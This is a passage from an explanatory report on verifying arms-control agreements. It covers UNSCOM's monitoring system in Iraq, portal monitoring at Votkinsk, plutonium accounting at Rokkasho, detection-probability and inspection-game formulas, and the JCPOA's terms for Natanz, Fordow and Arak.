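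The limit made it easier to judge whether a finished missile was permitted, but it also meant Iraq could use a legal missile industry as cover for prohibited work. A ban on all ballistic missiles would have removed that cover, though some ambiguity would have remained because machine shops also serve civilian industry.

### Why no one inspects biological facilities under a treaty

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing and possessing biological weapons, but it still has no counterpart to the OPCW. UNSCOM's biological inspections were an exception that the Security Council imposed on Iraq.

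Forbidden biological work is technically very hard to identify. Pathogens are microscopic, and much of the research needed to defend against them is similar or identical to weapons research. An owner can quickly convert peaceful work to weapons work, and the small production equipment that appeared in the 1990s made it even harder to judge a facility from a distance. The quantities involved are also small. Iraq acknowledged making about 8,500 litres of liquid anthrax, according to the Middle East Policy Council article, and a single road tanker could carry that.

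There are also far more places to inspect than in the nuclear industry. Hospitals, universities, drug companies and food producers all work with micro-organisms. Vaynman and Volpe report that negotiators discussing an inspection system cited the spread of relevant equipment to "almost every corner of the world".

But politics shaped the treaty from the start. Its drafters left out verification because the Soviet Union would not have accepted the necessary on-site inspections. The United States was willing to sign anyway because it had already decided to end its own biological weapons programme, saw little military value in such weapons, and assumed that the Soviet Union had little reason to cheat. That last assumption was a serious misjudgement, as the Soviet Union invested heavily in a secret programme after signing.

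Biotechnology companies opposed later attempts to add inspections because they were competing over new discoveries and feared that inspectors would reveal their work. Negotiations on a verification protocol, a supplementary treaty with inspection rules, failed in 2002.

Vaynman and Volpe give modern biotechnology and chemical technology the same ratings: low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration. These ratings therefore can't explain why the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors and the biological weapons treaty does not. They attribute the difference to the state of the two industries. Chemical companies had few valuable secrets left by the 1990s and were used to regulation, while biotechnology companies had much more to lose.

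The explanation is plausible, but Vaynman and Volpe had to study the negotiations to decide whether military or civilian integration mattered more. The ratings alone would not have predicted which industry would accept inspectors. The theory also does not readily explain why states signed a biological treaty at all, and Vaynman and Volpe count that case as only moderate support.

The technical problems make inspection expensive and intrusive but not impossible, as UNSCOM's eventual success at Al Hakam showed. No group of governments has yet voluntarily accepted that expense and intrusion. Even a well-funded inspectorate might miss a small secret laboratory, so governments would have to decide whether catching some violations was worth exposing many legitimate facilities to inspectors.

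### Can states make misuse easier to see?

One objection is that distinguishability is partly a choice, since governments can write rules that make a violation visible and owners can build plants that are easy to check. If so, a low rating describes the technology as it stands when negotiations begin, and negotiators can improve that rating.

Inspectors could not tell by looking at the chillers from Al Hakam whether Iraq would use them in a hospital or a weapons plant. But Iraq had to report any move thirty days in advance, so moving a chiller without notice was a breach whatever its purpose. Because the chillers were tagged, inspectors could check where they were, which was easier than judging what Iraq intended to do with them.

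Plant design could also make forbidden use easier to detect. If Iraq had been willing to replace Al Hakam's spray drier with one that could make only coarse powder, fine powder or a second drier would have been a clear warning. Inspectors would still have had to check that nobody had altered the drier. The change would have made misuse easier to detect only at the drying step, because the fermenters would have remained suitable for growing anthrax.

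Vaynman and Volpe allow for this, because their ratings depend partly on how owners develop and deploy a technology. Moving missiles into silos, for example, made verification easier, even though nobody did it for that purpose. States can also draw the legal line at an activity they can observe. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but left states free to produce them, because use is much easier to see than production.

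However, an owner who wants to cheat can design a facility to hide its misuse. Iraq built its uranium enrichment plant at Tarmiya without a security fence or a visible electricity supply, so Western analysts studying photographs thought it had little strategic importance. The plant drew its power through an underground cable from a substation several kilometres away and stood inside a larger military zone that already protected it, according to Tucker. Iraq had also chosen an enrichment method from the 1940s that few American photo analysts knew. A rule about fences or power lines would have helped only if inspectors had known about the plant and been able to enforce the rule.

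Designed lines also have drawbacks. They forbid some harmless activity, such as moving a chiller to an ordinary factory, and somebody has to check compliance. If checking requires a sensor inside a plant, the owner will want to know what else it records. Better detection can therefore reveal more about the plant, although limiting what the sensor measures may reduce the problem.

The objection is strongest for a declared site whose owner benefits from proving that its work is permitted. Rules and equipment can then narrow what inspectors need to see. The objection is much weaker for an owner like Iraq, which looked for gaps in the rules and kept other sites secret. For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with a capability instead of who may possess it. They acknowledge that other states could then respond only after the damage is done, which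 for a biological weapon could mean after an attack.

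## How continuous monitoring of a working site is carried out

UNSCOM began building its system for monitoring working sites once Iraq accepted long-term monitoring in November 1993. It had carried out 44 inspections in the previous thirty months. In the next ten months it carried out or started another 29, and all but five were for setting up the new system, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the Status of the Implementation* (1994).

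UNSCOM's method was to list every dual-use item in Iraq and then keep track of each one. The United Nations' *Seventh report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1994) explains that the aim was to deter Iraq from secretly reviving its banned programmes, or to detect an attempt in time.

A factory director who wants to use his large rocket-propellant mixer for a banned missile could leave it off the list he gives the inspectors, move it to another site, run it at night, or buy a second one. No single check covers all four, so UNSCOM combined several.

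### Declarations, baseline inspections and site protocols

Iraq had to declare its dual-use sites, equipment and activities, and update the declarations every six months. It first asked UNSCOM to accept reports it had already submitted. UNSCOM refused because the reports were too poor to use for planning the monitoring, and Iraq sent new declarations in January 1994.

The declarations gave inspectors a starting point, but asking for more detail didn't always help. UNMOVIC later concluded that inspectors had collected a great deal of information from Iraq "just in case" and never used much of it, even though Iraqi officials had to compile it and inspectors had to file it.

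The *baseline inspection* is meant to catch a director who leaves his mixer off the list. A team visits the site, compares it with the declaration, decides whether the site needs monitoring, and recommends what to tag and where to put instruments. By October 1994, 27 teams had done this kind of work. The sites they visited included 22 in oil and petrochemicals and 12 connected mainly with fertiliser production, industries that UNSCOM had never inspected.

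The biological inspections showed how much a declaration can leave out. In January 1994 Iraq declared 35 biological sites and answered only some of UNSCOM's questions about them. In June a team visited sites that Iraq had not declared and concluded that eight of them needed monitoring. Over the summer another team found more undeclared sites, and undeclared equipment at declared sites.

UNSCOM then wrote a *monitoring and verification protocol* for each site, a file that described the site and how to inspect it. For a chemical plant, the file covered the layout, processes, raw materials and waste, and the team recommended how often inspectors should return. At the fertiliser plants, teams also recorded each plant's capacity and normal output. With a record like this, an inspector new to the plant can notice that it is using twice its normal amount of some ingredient.

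The protocols took a lot of work to write. The team that drafted most of the biological protocols made three ten-day trips to Iraq in the summer of 1994 and spent six days writing in Bahrain after each. In October, the United Nations reported that UNSCOM had finished about 30 missile protocols and was preparing about 50 chemical ones. UNSCOM planned about 75 for biological sites but still lacked some of the information it needed.

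### Tags, cameras and air samplers

A tag is a numbered label that nobody can remove or replace without leaving signs. If a site's director moves a tagged mixer to another site, inspectors will notice that it is missing and will recognise it if they find it elsewhere. Over eleven days in early summer 1994, one team described, photographed and tagged 330 pieces of equipment at 31 biological sites.

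UNSCOM also tagged more than 1,300 of Iraq's permitted missiles. It placed the tags so that inspectors would find out if anyone altered a missile to fly further. An earlier team had measured and photographed the main parts of each type, which gave later inspectors a standard for comparison. Up to three times a year, UNSCOM could choose as many as a tenth of the missiles, and Iraq would have to bring them together for checking.

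Tags get damaged in working factories, and inspectors then have to find out whether the cause was tampering or ordinary wear. In September 1994, UNSCOM sent a team partly to find out why some of its tags on biological equipment were damaged or missing. A tag also can't show how a machine has been used. If a factory director runs a tagged mixer at night without moving it, the tag will still be intact in the morning.

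To address that problem, UNSCOM installed more than fifty cameras at missile plants in July 1994. The cameras monitored steps that a missile programme would have trouble avoiding, such as mixing propellant, balancing gyroscopes, assembling warheads and testing engines. Each system recorded at the site and transmitted the signal to Baghdad, where a second machine recorded it.

The cameras had mundane problems. Sunlight blinded some of them at certain times of day, dust covered lenses, power cuts left rooms dark, and in some places heat stopped the signal from getting through. Reviewing the recordings also took a lot of time.

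UNMOVIC reported that Iraq often avoided using equipment that had a camera pointed at it. It is unclear whether the cameras prevented misuse or led Iraq to do the same work on other machines. The cameras were useful for showing whether Iraqi staff were preparing for an inspection they weren't supposed to know about.

UNMOVIC found cameras more useful at missile sites than at biological ones, probably because inspectors can recognise a missile engine on video but can't tell from a recording of a closed fermenter what is growing in it.

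Chemical plants have the same difficulty, so UNSCOM wanted instruments that could detect the substances themselves. By October 1994 it had four air samplers at one site and planned twenty more, along with flow meters to measure how much liquid passed through the pipes. Once the laboratory in Baghdad was ready, its staff would analyse the samples and send any with unusual readings abroad for a second analysis. The results depended on the wind and the chemical process, so UNSCOM planned to spend six to eight weeks trying the samplers inside and outside buildings to find where they worked best.

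A clean sample is weak evidence of compliance, particularly if the owner has had time to wash the equipment. Inspectors found traces of the nerve agent VX on Iraqi process equipment only in 1997, when they already knew that Iraq had made VX and which plant it had used. UNMOVIC concluded that inspectors should take samples early, routinely and from many points, because a few samples can create false confidence.

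### Resident teams, aircraft and import notices

UNSCOM ran the system from the Canal Hotel in Baghdad. It planned for a staff of about 80, but most would not be weapons inspectors. The figure included the crews of the German helicopters, medical staff, interpreters and communications staff. The first resident missile and chemical groups had four members each.

The missile group arrived on 17 August 1994 and made more than forty visits in about its first seven weeks. UNSCOM expected missile groups to make over 150 visits a year to just over thirty facilities, or about five visits to each. Between visits, UNSCOM relied on the tags and cameras.

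Resident inspectors can notice things that the instruments were not set up to detect. They can open a door, ask a manager why a production line has stopped, and compare the answer with the written protocol. But governments lent UNSCOM its experts, usually for only three to six months, and according to UNMOVIC, new arrivals spent much of their time learning about the sites and the people there. The written protocols partly made up for their unfamiliarity with the sites.

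Aircraft helped inspectors decide which sites to visit. By October 1994, helicopter teams had made about 500 flights over Iraqi sites, all without notice, and an American U-2 high-altitude spy plane flying for UNSCOM had made 224, at a rate of one or two a week. Analysts kept the photographs in a library and compared them with later ones to find new buildings or other changes.

UNSCOM's ability to find undeclared facilities would have been "greatly diminished" without its aircraft, according to the United Nations' *Eighth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1994). Iraq was still objecting to every U-2 flight at the time. Aerial photographs can show a new building but not what is inside it, so inspectors also had to go inside.

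The director's remaining option is to buy a second mixer. To catch this, UNSCOM and the IAEA designed a system in which the exporting country and Iraq would each report the sale of any listed item. If only one reported it, inspectors would know something was wrong. The exporter had to notify the UN but did not need its permission, because the designers did not want to overburden governments.

The system was not yet operating in 1994, when sanctions still restricted these imports. The Security Council approved it in March 1996, and inspectors then checked equipment when it entered Iraq and again after Iraq had installed it. Iraq welcomed the arrangement because it made some legitimate purchases possible. The system was weak against smuggling, which neither seller nor buyer reports, and against equipment that Iraq built itself.

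This work was not very expensive by military standards. UNSCOM and the IAEA expected to have spent $81.5 million by the end of 1994, including the cost of removing Iraq's nuclear fuel, and to need about $25 million for 1995. The 1995 figure excluded the experts' salaries and the monitoring equipment, which UNSCOM expected governments to provide. But the money was due to run out at the end of 1994, and the United Nations reported that the constant search for contributions was taking up UNSCOM managers' time.

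### How well it worked in Iraq

UNMOVIC credited the system with results. Iraq had concealed some banned missile projects in 1992 and 1993, and UNMOVIC found that they stopped once monitoring was fully running and that Iraq returned to banned missile work only between 1999 and 2002, after inspections had ended. Hussein Kamel, after his defection, and other senior Iraqis told inspectors that the system had deterred Iraq from resuming its banned programmes.

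UNMOVIC's account warrants caution because, by its own estimate, UNMOVIC had kept about a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff, so it was judging work that some of its own people had done. The gyroscope project carried out at monitored facilities in 1993 and 1994 also does not fit the account well. The account may still be right if the project ended as the full monitoring system came into operation, since UNSCOM aimed some of its cameras at gyroscope work.

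Incomplete declarations are a bigger problem. According to the United Nations, UNSCOM admitted in December 1994 that it could not be certain it was monitoring everything it should, because Iraq had not given a credible account of its past programmes. Iraq's biological declarations had been so poor that UNSCOM could not establish a reliable baseline, and biological monitoring was only just beginning on an interim basis. Iraq did not admit the real purpose of Al Hakam until seven months later.

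However, UNMOVIC was writing in 2007, four years after the invasion. The Iraq Survey Group had already searched the country and questioned many of the people involved, so a large revived programme would probably have come to light. The timing of Iraq's banned missile work also counts in favour of monitoring. Iraq was under sanctions throughout, including when it resumed that work, so sanctions alone can't explain why it held back earlier. The threat of military force may explain some of that restraint.

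The evidence that monitoring restrained Iraq is fairly good for missiles, where the baseline was most complete and the cameras worked best, but much weaker for biological weapons. UNSCOM could not have known in 1994 how well monitoring was working in either area, because much of the best evidence came later, from defectors and the occupation.

### The gate at Votkinsk

In Iraq, a few inspectors tried to track thousands of items across the country. The United States and the Soviet Union solved a narrower problem by watching the exit of one factory, an arrangement called *portal monitoring*.

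Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range. A factory in Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city, had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, and went on making the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed.

The SS-20 and SS-25 missiles were very hard to tell apart from outside. Their first stages were similar, and they travelled in similar canisters on similar railway wagons. The clearest difference was inside the canister, where the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the second stage was 2.87 metres long in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25, so the monitoring had to detect a difference of 20 centimetres inside a closed canister.

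Up to thirty American inspectors could live beside the factory and watch its gates around the clock for as long as thirteen years. They also patrolled the perimeter so that nobody could take a missile out another way. When a railway wagon large and heavy enough to carry a banned missile came out, they could weigh it, measure it and take an image of its contents to find the missile's length and diameter.

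Eight times a year, the Americans could also pick a missile, have its canister opened and look inside. This was meant to catch an SS-20 hidden in an SS-25 canister. Most missiles would go unopened, but the factory's managers could not know which ones the Americans would choose.

The American inspectors had no right to enter the factory, which was assembling some of the most modern missiles in the Soviet arsenal. They needed to learn only the size and weight of what came out, so keeping them outside limited the exposure that Vaynman and Volpe see as an obstacle to inspection.

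The imaging equipment, a very large X-ray machine called CargoScan, was still not working a year after the treaty took effect. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet officials had to approve the technical documents, Soviet engineers had to finish the buildings, and the Americans had to ship and test the machine. The two governments signed an agreement on equipment and procedures in December 1989.

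In March 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union still disagreed about whether CargoScan was ready. A missile left the factory during the dispute, which Lifflander (2015) describes as a rare low point in carrying out the INF Treaty. Until the scanner worked, inspectors had to rely on external measurements and on opening canisters.

Soviet inspectors had matching rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. The United States was not assembling any missile that resembled a banned one, so the Soviet Union had less need to monitor the gate there. American negotiators accepted the monitoring for the sake of reciprocity. After the treaty's second year, each side would lose the right to watch the other's gate if the Soviet Union went twelve months without assembling a missile that resembled a banned one.

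Portal monitoring suited Votkinsk because missiles are big, come out of the factory whole and have to leave by rail. Inspectors could count finished missiles without understanding how the factory made them. But the method needed up to thirty people for a single plant, and it could not show whether another factory was secretly assembling SS-20s. It would be much less useful for a product that fits in a bag, such as eight kilograms of plutonium metal, which takes up less than half a litre.

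### Accounting for plutonium at Rokkasho

At a plutonium plant, the IAEA aims to detect the loss of eight kilograms within a month. It calls this amount a "significant quantity", meaning roughly what a state would need for one bomb.

The Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan is one of the hardest sites to monitor continuously. It separates plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel and is designed to process 800 tonnes of fuel a year. It began processing fuel in 2006, but its owner, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, has repeatedly postponed full commercial operation.

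*Advanced Safeguards Approaches for New Reprocessing Facilities* (Durst, Therios and colleagues, 2007) describes how material moves through a reprocessing plant. Machines cut the fuel into short pieces, which dissolve in hot nitric acid. The solution goes into a tank, where staff measure its volume and sample it to find out how much plutonium it contains. Chemical extraction then separates the plutonium from the uranium and the waste, and staff measure the plutonium solution in a second tank. The plant then mixes this solution with some of the uranium and turns the mixture into a powder for storage.

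The IAEA checks these measurements with a method called *material accounting*, which works like a shop's stocktaking. For a given period, inspectors calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + material received − material sent out − closing stock

If nobody has taken anything and every measurement is perfect, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts is zero. In practice, measurements are imperfect, so the difference is usually a little above or below zero, and inspectors have to decide whether it comes from error or theft.

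At a plant this large, small errors matter. Rokkasho could produce as much as 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, according to Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002), so one significant quantity, eight kilograms, is a thousandth of the yearly flow. If inspectors consistently missed one per cent of the plutonium, they would lose track of 80 kilograms a year. Even at 0.3 per cent, they would lose track of 24 kilograms, or three significant quantities.

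Balancing the accounts every month helps, because only about 670 kilograms would pass through in that time. But a one per cent error on that amount is just under seven kilograms, almost as much as the loss inspectors are looking for. An owner could also take one kilogram a month and stay well within the error.

Some of the error comes from material that is hard to measure. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, give an example from a small German plant at Karlsruhe. Cutting up the fuel left fine solid particles in the solution, some of which probably contained plutonium. The operator filtered them out of the samples before analysis, so they went into the waste unmeasured. The quantities were very small, but they made the plant's material accounts harder to balance.

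The amount of plutonium entering the plant is also uncertain. Fuel arrives in sealed rods, and Durst and colleagues wrote that inspectors still needed an accurate way to measure the plutonium inside them. They also wanted instruments that could continuously measure plutonium in the plant's solutions to within one per cent. They accepted that accounting alone could not meet the IAEA's goal at a large plant.

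### What inspectors add to the accounts

Inspectors can strengthen the accounts by making their own measurements. When the IAEA first inspected a reprocessing plant, at West Valley in New York State in 1969, its staff mostly watched the operator take readings and wrote them down. The IAEA and Japan have jointly run an on-site laboratory at Rokkasho since 2005, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority.

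Inspectors can also follow the liquid between the main measuring points, a method called *solution monitoring*. Instruments record how much solution is in each tank, and a drop in one should match a rise in another. The staff at Karlsruhe did an early version of this by hand, copying readings from the paper charts of 25 tanks. The charts belonged to the operator, who could in theory have falsified them, but to do it convincingly he would have had to make many charts agree with one another. Burr, Coulter and colleagues (2003), in *Solution Monitoring*, expected the method to be challenging but extremely useful at large plants, where they too thought measurement error would prevent accounting from meeting its goals.

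Inspectors use seals and cameras to check that material hasn't been disturbed between visits. A seal is a uniquely marked fastening that doesn't keep people out but can't be opened and closed again without leaving a trace. Once inspectors have measured a container of plutonium powder, they can seal it and point a camera at the store. If the seal is intact at the next visit and the recording shows nothing unusual, they don't have to measure the powder again.

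Inspectors call this unbroken record *continuity of knowledge*. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, even by accident, the record has a gap, and the inspectors may have to measure everything in the store again to close it.

At another Japanese plutonium site, the IAEA has used something like portal monitoring inside the plant. According to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, the IAEA divided the site into sectors and checked material crossing between them, using automatic instruments, seals and cameras, or resident inspectors. This narrows down where to look if material goes missing.

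This monitoring still requires people. Karlsruhe needed inspectors on duty or on call around the clock, although it could process only about thirty tonnes of fuel a year. Rokkasho's capacity is more than 25 times as large, so the IAEA has tried to automate as much of the monitoring there as it can.

When monitoring is automated, inspectors must decide whose instruments to trust. Rokkasho's owner split the signals from some of its own equipment so that the inspectors received a copy, according to *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*. This is cheaper than installing a second set of sensors, but it makes the inspectors depend on sensors that belong to the company they are checking. Durst and colleagues thought the IAEA was too strict about independence from the operator. They proposed that it require independence for the most important measurements and use the operator's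 other instruments as supporting evidence.

That seems reasonable for a plant whose owner wants to prove it is following the rules. The Karlsruhe charts suggest that untrusted data can be useful when there is a lot of it and the different parts have to be consistent with each other. Using such data would have been riskier in Iraq, where officials had already given inspectors false accounts and forged documents.

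Monitoring is also much easier to install before a plant opens. IAEA staff checked Rokkasho's design from around 1996, when construction began, and could inspect pipework that radiation would later make inaccessible. At West Valley, they had arrived after the plant was running. The IAEA started planning in 2005 for a fuel factory on the Rokkasho site, and *J-MOX Project*, by Chew, Emmer and colleagues, describes installing monitoring equipment there during construction.

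Greenpeace doubted that such measures would be enough, arguing in 2002 that someone could take tens of kilograms of plutonium a year from Rokkasho without the IAEA detecting it. Greenpeace campaigned against the plant, but its figure is plausible if inspectors rely on material accounting alone. Specialists who support reprocessing inspections agree that measurement error is a serious limit.

They disagree about how much the other measures make up for it. To get plutonium out of Rokkasho, a thief would have to keep the amount within the measurement error and also either draw off solution without disturbing the tank readings or take powder from a store under seals and cameras. That is clearly harder than fooling the accounts, but it is difficult to say how much harder. Engineers can calculate a measuring tank's error from repeated tests, but the chance that someone will get around the cameras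 and seals depends on how clever and determined he is.

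## Breakout time, detection time and the odds of catching a violation

Catching a violation achieves very little if the owner finishes the weapon before governments have responded.

*Breakout time* is how long an owner needs to get from the decision to violate to the prohibited result, such as enough enriched uranium for a bomb. *Detection time* runs from the start of the violation until inspectors or intelligence services recognise it. Monitoring gives useful warning only if:

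detection time + response time < breakout time

Response time is easy to underestimate. In 1992, Iraq held out for about a month after the Security Council condemned its refusal to destroy its missile machinery. A state with powerful allies on the Council could probably stall for much longer.

### How dismantling changes the calculation

Dismantling lengthens breakout time, but it may also lengthen detection time if the owner rebuilds at a site inspectors don't know about.

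Suppose the owner of an intact enrichment plant could produce enough uranium for a bomb in three months, and inspectors with cameras at the plant would notice within two weeks. If the plant were dismantled, the owner would need a year to build a secret replacement and produce the uranium. How soon inspectors would find the replacement depends on where they are allowed to go.

| | Plant kept and monitored | Plant dismantled, inspectors may visit only declared sites | Plant dismantled, inspectors may search anywhere |
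|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time | 3 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Detection time | ½ month | 11 months | 4 months |
| Time left to respond | 2½ months | 1 month | 8 months |

If governments need two months to respond, monitoring gives them enough warning, but dismantling without search rights does not. Dismantling with search rights gives them more than three times as much warning as monitoring does, and it is the only option that gives enough warning if they need six months.

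This comparison slightly overstates the case for monitoring, because an owner who keeps a declared plant can still take the slow, hidden route of building a secret one, as well as the quick, visible route of misusing the declared one. Monitoring is therefore better only if keeping the declared plant makes a secret one less likely or easier to find. It might, because the country's engineers would work at a known site, where inspectors may notice if they leave, and the owner would have a legal industry to lose.

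On the other hand, a declared plant can help a secret one. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, warned that a state could use a declared enrichment plant as cover for buying parts. It could also feed the secret plant partly enriched uranium from the declared one, so the secret plant could be much smaller. Even without that help, a secret plant is hard to find. Cochran quotes an estimate by the physicist Marvin Miller that a centrifuge plant able to make 25 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium a year might cover only 500 square metres and use less than 100 kilowatts.

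### The IAEA's quantities and deadlines

The IAEA has working targets for how much material it wants to detect and how quickly. The amount is called the "significant quantity". For plutonium, it is eight kilograms, the amount inspectors look for at Rokkasho. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium counts as highly enriched if at least 20 per cent of it is uranium-235, compared with about 0.7 per cent in nature. For uranium below 20 per cent, which a state would have to enrich further, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

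The IAEA then estimates the "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. It assumes that the state has already built the necessary workshops, practised with substitute materials, and assembled and tested the rest of the bomb. The estimate excludes the time to transport the material and put the weapon together.

The "timeliness goal" is the IAEA's target time for detecting a sudden removal of a significant quantity. Cochran quotes the goals from an earlier edition of the agency's glossary, where they apply to states that the IAEA has not cleared of undeclared nuclear activities.

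| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in chemical compounds or fresh fuel | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 3–12 months | 1 year |

In the top two rows, the goal is longer than the conversion time. A state could take plutonium metal the day after an inspection and finish the bomb parts in ten days, almost three weeks before the next inspection. Cochran thought ten days was realistic because he calculated that American workers had made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less.

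He didn't think faster inspections would solve the problem. Even if inspectors noticed the loss at once, ten days would be too short for the IAEA's staff to write a report and for its board to take the matter to the Security Council, let alone for diplomacy to work. He also reported that the IAEA inspected less often than its own goals required, because it lacked money and member states resisted.

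Cochran also complained that the significant quantities are about eight times too large, but this is harder to accept as a general rule. His own organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council, estimated that a technically advanced state could build a one-kiloton weapon with one kilogram of plutonium. A less capable state would need six kilograms for a 20-kiloton weapon, somewhat more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. The IAEA's figure of eight kilograms, which also allows for material lost in manufacturing, is clearly too high for a skilled weapon builder but not far off for a beginner.

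In the IAEA's defence, the experts who proposed these targets in 1977 called them provisional guidelines for planning inspections. The conversion times are also pessimistic for most countries because they assume that everything else is ready. A state that had never tested the non-nuclear parts of a bomb would probably need much longer than ten days.

If Cochran is right about conversion times, no inspection schedule can give adequate warning at a store of separated plutonium. He concluded that countries without nuclear weapons should not have such stores, or the plants that produce plutonium and enriched uranium. Japan's government and the IAEA have taken a different view at the Rokkasho plant. The arrangement makes sense if Japan is very unlikely to want a bomb and would have a lot to lose by being caught, but the plant's instruments can't confirm either judgement.

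### The odds of finding an altered machine

Inspectors rarely have time to check everything, so detection is usually a matter of probability. Suppose a site has 1,000 sealed machines, the owner has altered 20, and inspectors choose 100 at random. Each altered machine has a 90 per cent chance of escaping the check. The chance that all 20 escape is roughly 0.9 to the power of 20, or 12 per cent, so the inspectors have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one.

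In general, if inspectors check n items out of N, and D of them are altered:

chance of detection ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^D

The IAEA turns this formula round to decide how many items to check. If β is the chance of failure it will accept:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

It commonly plans for a detection chance of 20, 50 or 90 per cent. For the 1,000 machines, this means checking 12, 35 or 109 of them. Checking all 1,000 instead of 109 would take about nine times as much work and raise the detection chance only from 90 to 100 per cent.

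The result depends heavily on how many items the owner has to alter. If he needs to alter only one machine, checking 100 gives the inspectors a 10 per cent chance of finding it. For nuclear material, the IAEA works out D from the significant quantity. If a store holds 200 containers with two kilograms of plutonium each, a thief has to empty four to get eight kilograms, and inspectors must check 88 containers for a 90 per cent chance of catching him. If he instead takes a little from many containers, inspectors are more likely to check an altered one, but they need much more precise measurements to recognise it.

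The 88 per cent figure assumes that the inspectors choose machines at random from a complete list, and that the owner can't predict their choice or swap machines after they make it. If the owner has another 20 machines in a hidden hall, sampling the declared ones will not find them.

Inspectors also have to recognise an altered machine when they check one. If they miss half of the altered machines they check, the chance of catching the owner drops from 88 to about 64 per cent. They may also wrongly flag sound machines. If each check of a sound machine had a one per cent chance of a false alarm, 100 checks of an honest site would produce at least one 63 per cent of the time. Inspectors would then have to investigate false alarms from most of their visits to honest owners.

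Repeating the check improves the odds, but it takes time. If inspectors check a fresh random tenth of the machines every month, they will need 22 months to have a 90 per cent chance of finding a single altered one. That is too slow for a breakout that takes three months.

### When cheating doesn't pay

Inspections can also work by deterring the owner from cheating. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys a branch of game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, that deals with this problem. This branch grew out of work on arms control in the 1960s and also covers auditing and environmental checks.

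A simple version has a state deciding whether to violate an agreement. If it complies, it gains and loses nothing. If it violates and inspectors don't catch it in time, it gains G. If they do catch it, it gets no gain and pays a penalty L. When the chance of timely detection is p, inspections deter the violation if:

p × L > (1 − p) × G

The left side is the expected penalty and the right side is the expected gain. Rearranging, p must be greater than G ÷ (G + L). If the penalty is three times as large as the gain, the chance of detection must be above one in four. If the penalty is only half the gain, it must be above two in three. The 88 per cent chance from the sampling example would deter a state unless it valued success at more than about seven times the penalty.

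One reason to inspect at random is that a factory director who knows inspectors always come on Mondays can cheat on Tuesdays. If the penalty is large enough and a visit on the day he cheats would expose him, unpredictable visits on one day in three can deter him on every day of the week.

Governments trying to stop a weapon care how soon they detect a violation. *Timely inspection and deterrence* adds a "critical time", the longest a violation can go on before detection comes too late to serve the agreement's purpose. In the simple version above, p then counts only detections that leave governments time to respond. *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) explains that if the players don't care about timing, a theorist can judge the inspector's test by just two numbers: the chance of a false alarm and the chance of missing a violation.

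The model's weakest point is probably the penalty, which depends on governments, not inspectors. If governments act on only half of reported violations, an 88 per cent chance of detection becomes a 44 per cent chance of punishment. Governments can also change their minds after a violation, when punishing it would harm their own interests and they want something else from the violator.

Nobody can measure G either. A leader who believes that only a bomb will keep him alive may accept almost any penalty, while one who wants it for prestige may be easy to deter. Deterrence also depends on the owner's estimate of the odds of being caught, which may be much higher or lower than the inspectors'. The IAEA calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", although it expects deterrence to grow as its ability to detect violations improves.

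The formula is still useful for comparing policies. It shows, for example, that a few more cameras can't make up for a government's unwillingness to impose penalties. It can't predict whether a particular leader will cheat.

### Natanz, Fordow and Arak

Iran agreed the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The plan dealt with each of Iran's three best-known nuclear sites differently.

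Iran kept enriching uranium at Natanz, under monitoring and limits. For ten years it could install no more than 5,060 centrifuges there, all of its oldest type, the IR-1. For fifteen years it could enrich uranium only at Natanz and only to 3.67 per cent, suitable for power-station fuel. Surplus centrifuges went into storage under continuous IAEA monitoring. Iran could test newer models, but for eight and a half years it could run only one machine of each of four types with uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance*.

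The underground site at Fordow combined conversion with monitored shutdown. Iran agreed to turn it into a research centre and keep all uranium out for fifteen years. It left 1,044 centrifuges in place, in six linked groups called cascades. Two cascades would spin without uranium and eventually make stable isotopes, non-radioactive forms of elements, in cooperation with Russia. The other four, about 700 machines, stood idle. Iran had to move the rest of Fordow's centrifuges into monitored storage.

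The reactor at Arak came closest to dismantling. Its original design used heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium and makes it a good source of plutonium for bombs. Iran had to remove the core and fill it with concrete so that nobody could use it again, according to a summary from US Senator Manchin's office. Iran could then rebuild the reactor to a design that would not produce weapons-grade plutonium. It also agreed to send the reactor's used fuel abroad for as long as the reactor operated, and not to separate plutonium from used fuel for fifteen years.

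Destroying the core of one reactor closed off a route to plutonium while leaving Iran with a reactor for research and medical isotopes. Iran cared much more about enrichment, and its negotiators were very unlikely to accept similar destruction at Natanz. Stored centrifuges are far easier to restart than a core filled with concrete, so the enrichment terms depended more on continued monitoring.

By January 2016 the IAEA had certified that Iran had removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, about two thirds of its total, and got rid of 98 per cent of its enriched uranium, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Iran kept 6,104 centrifuges installed, including those at Fordow.

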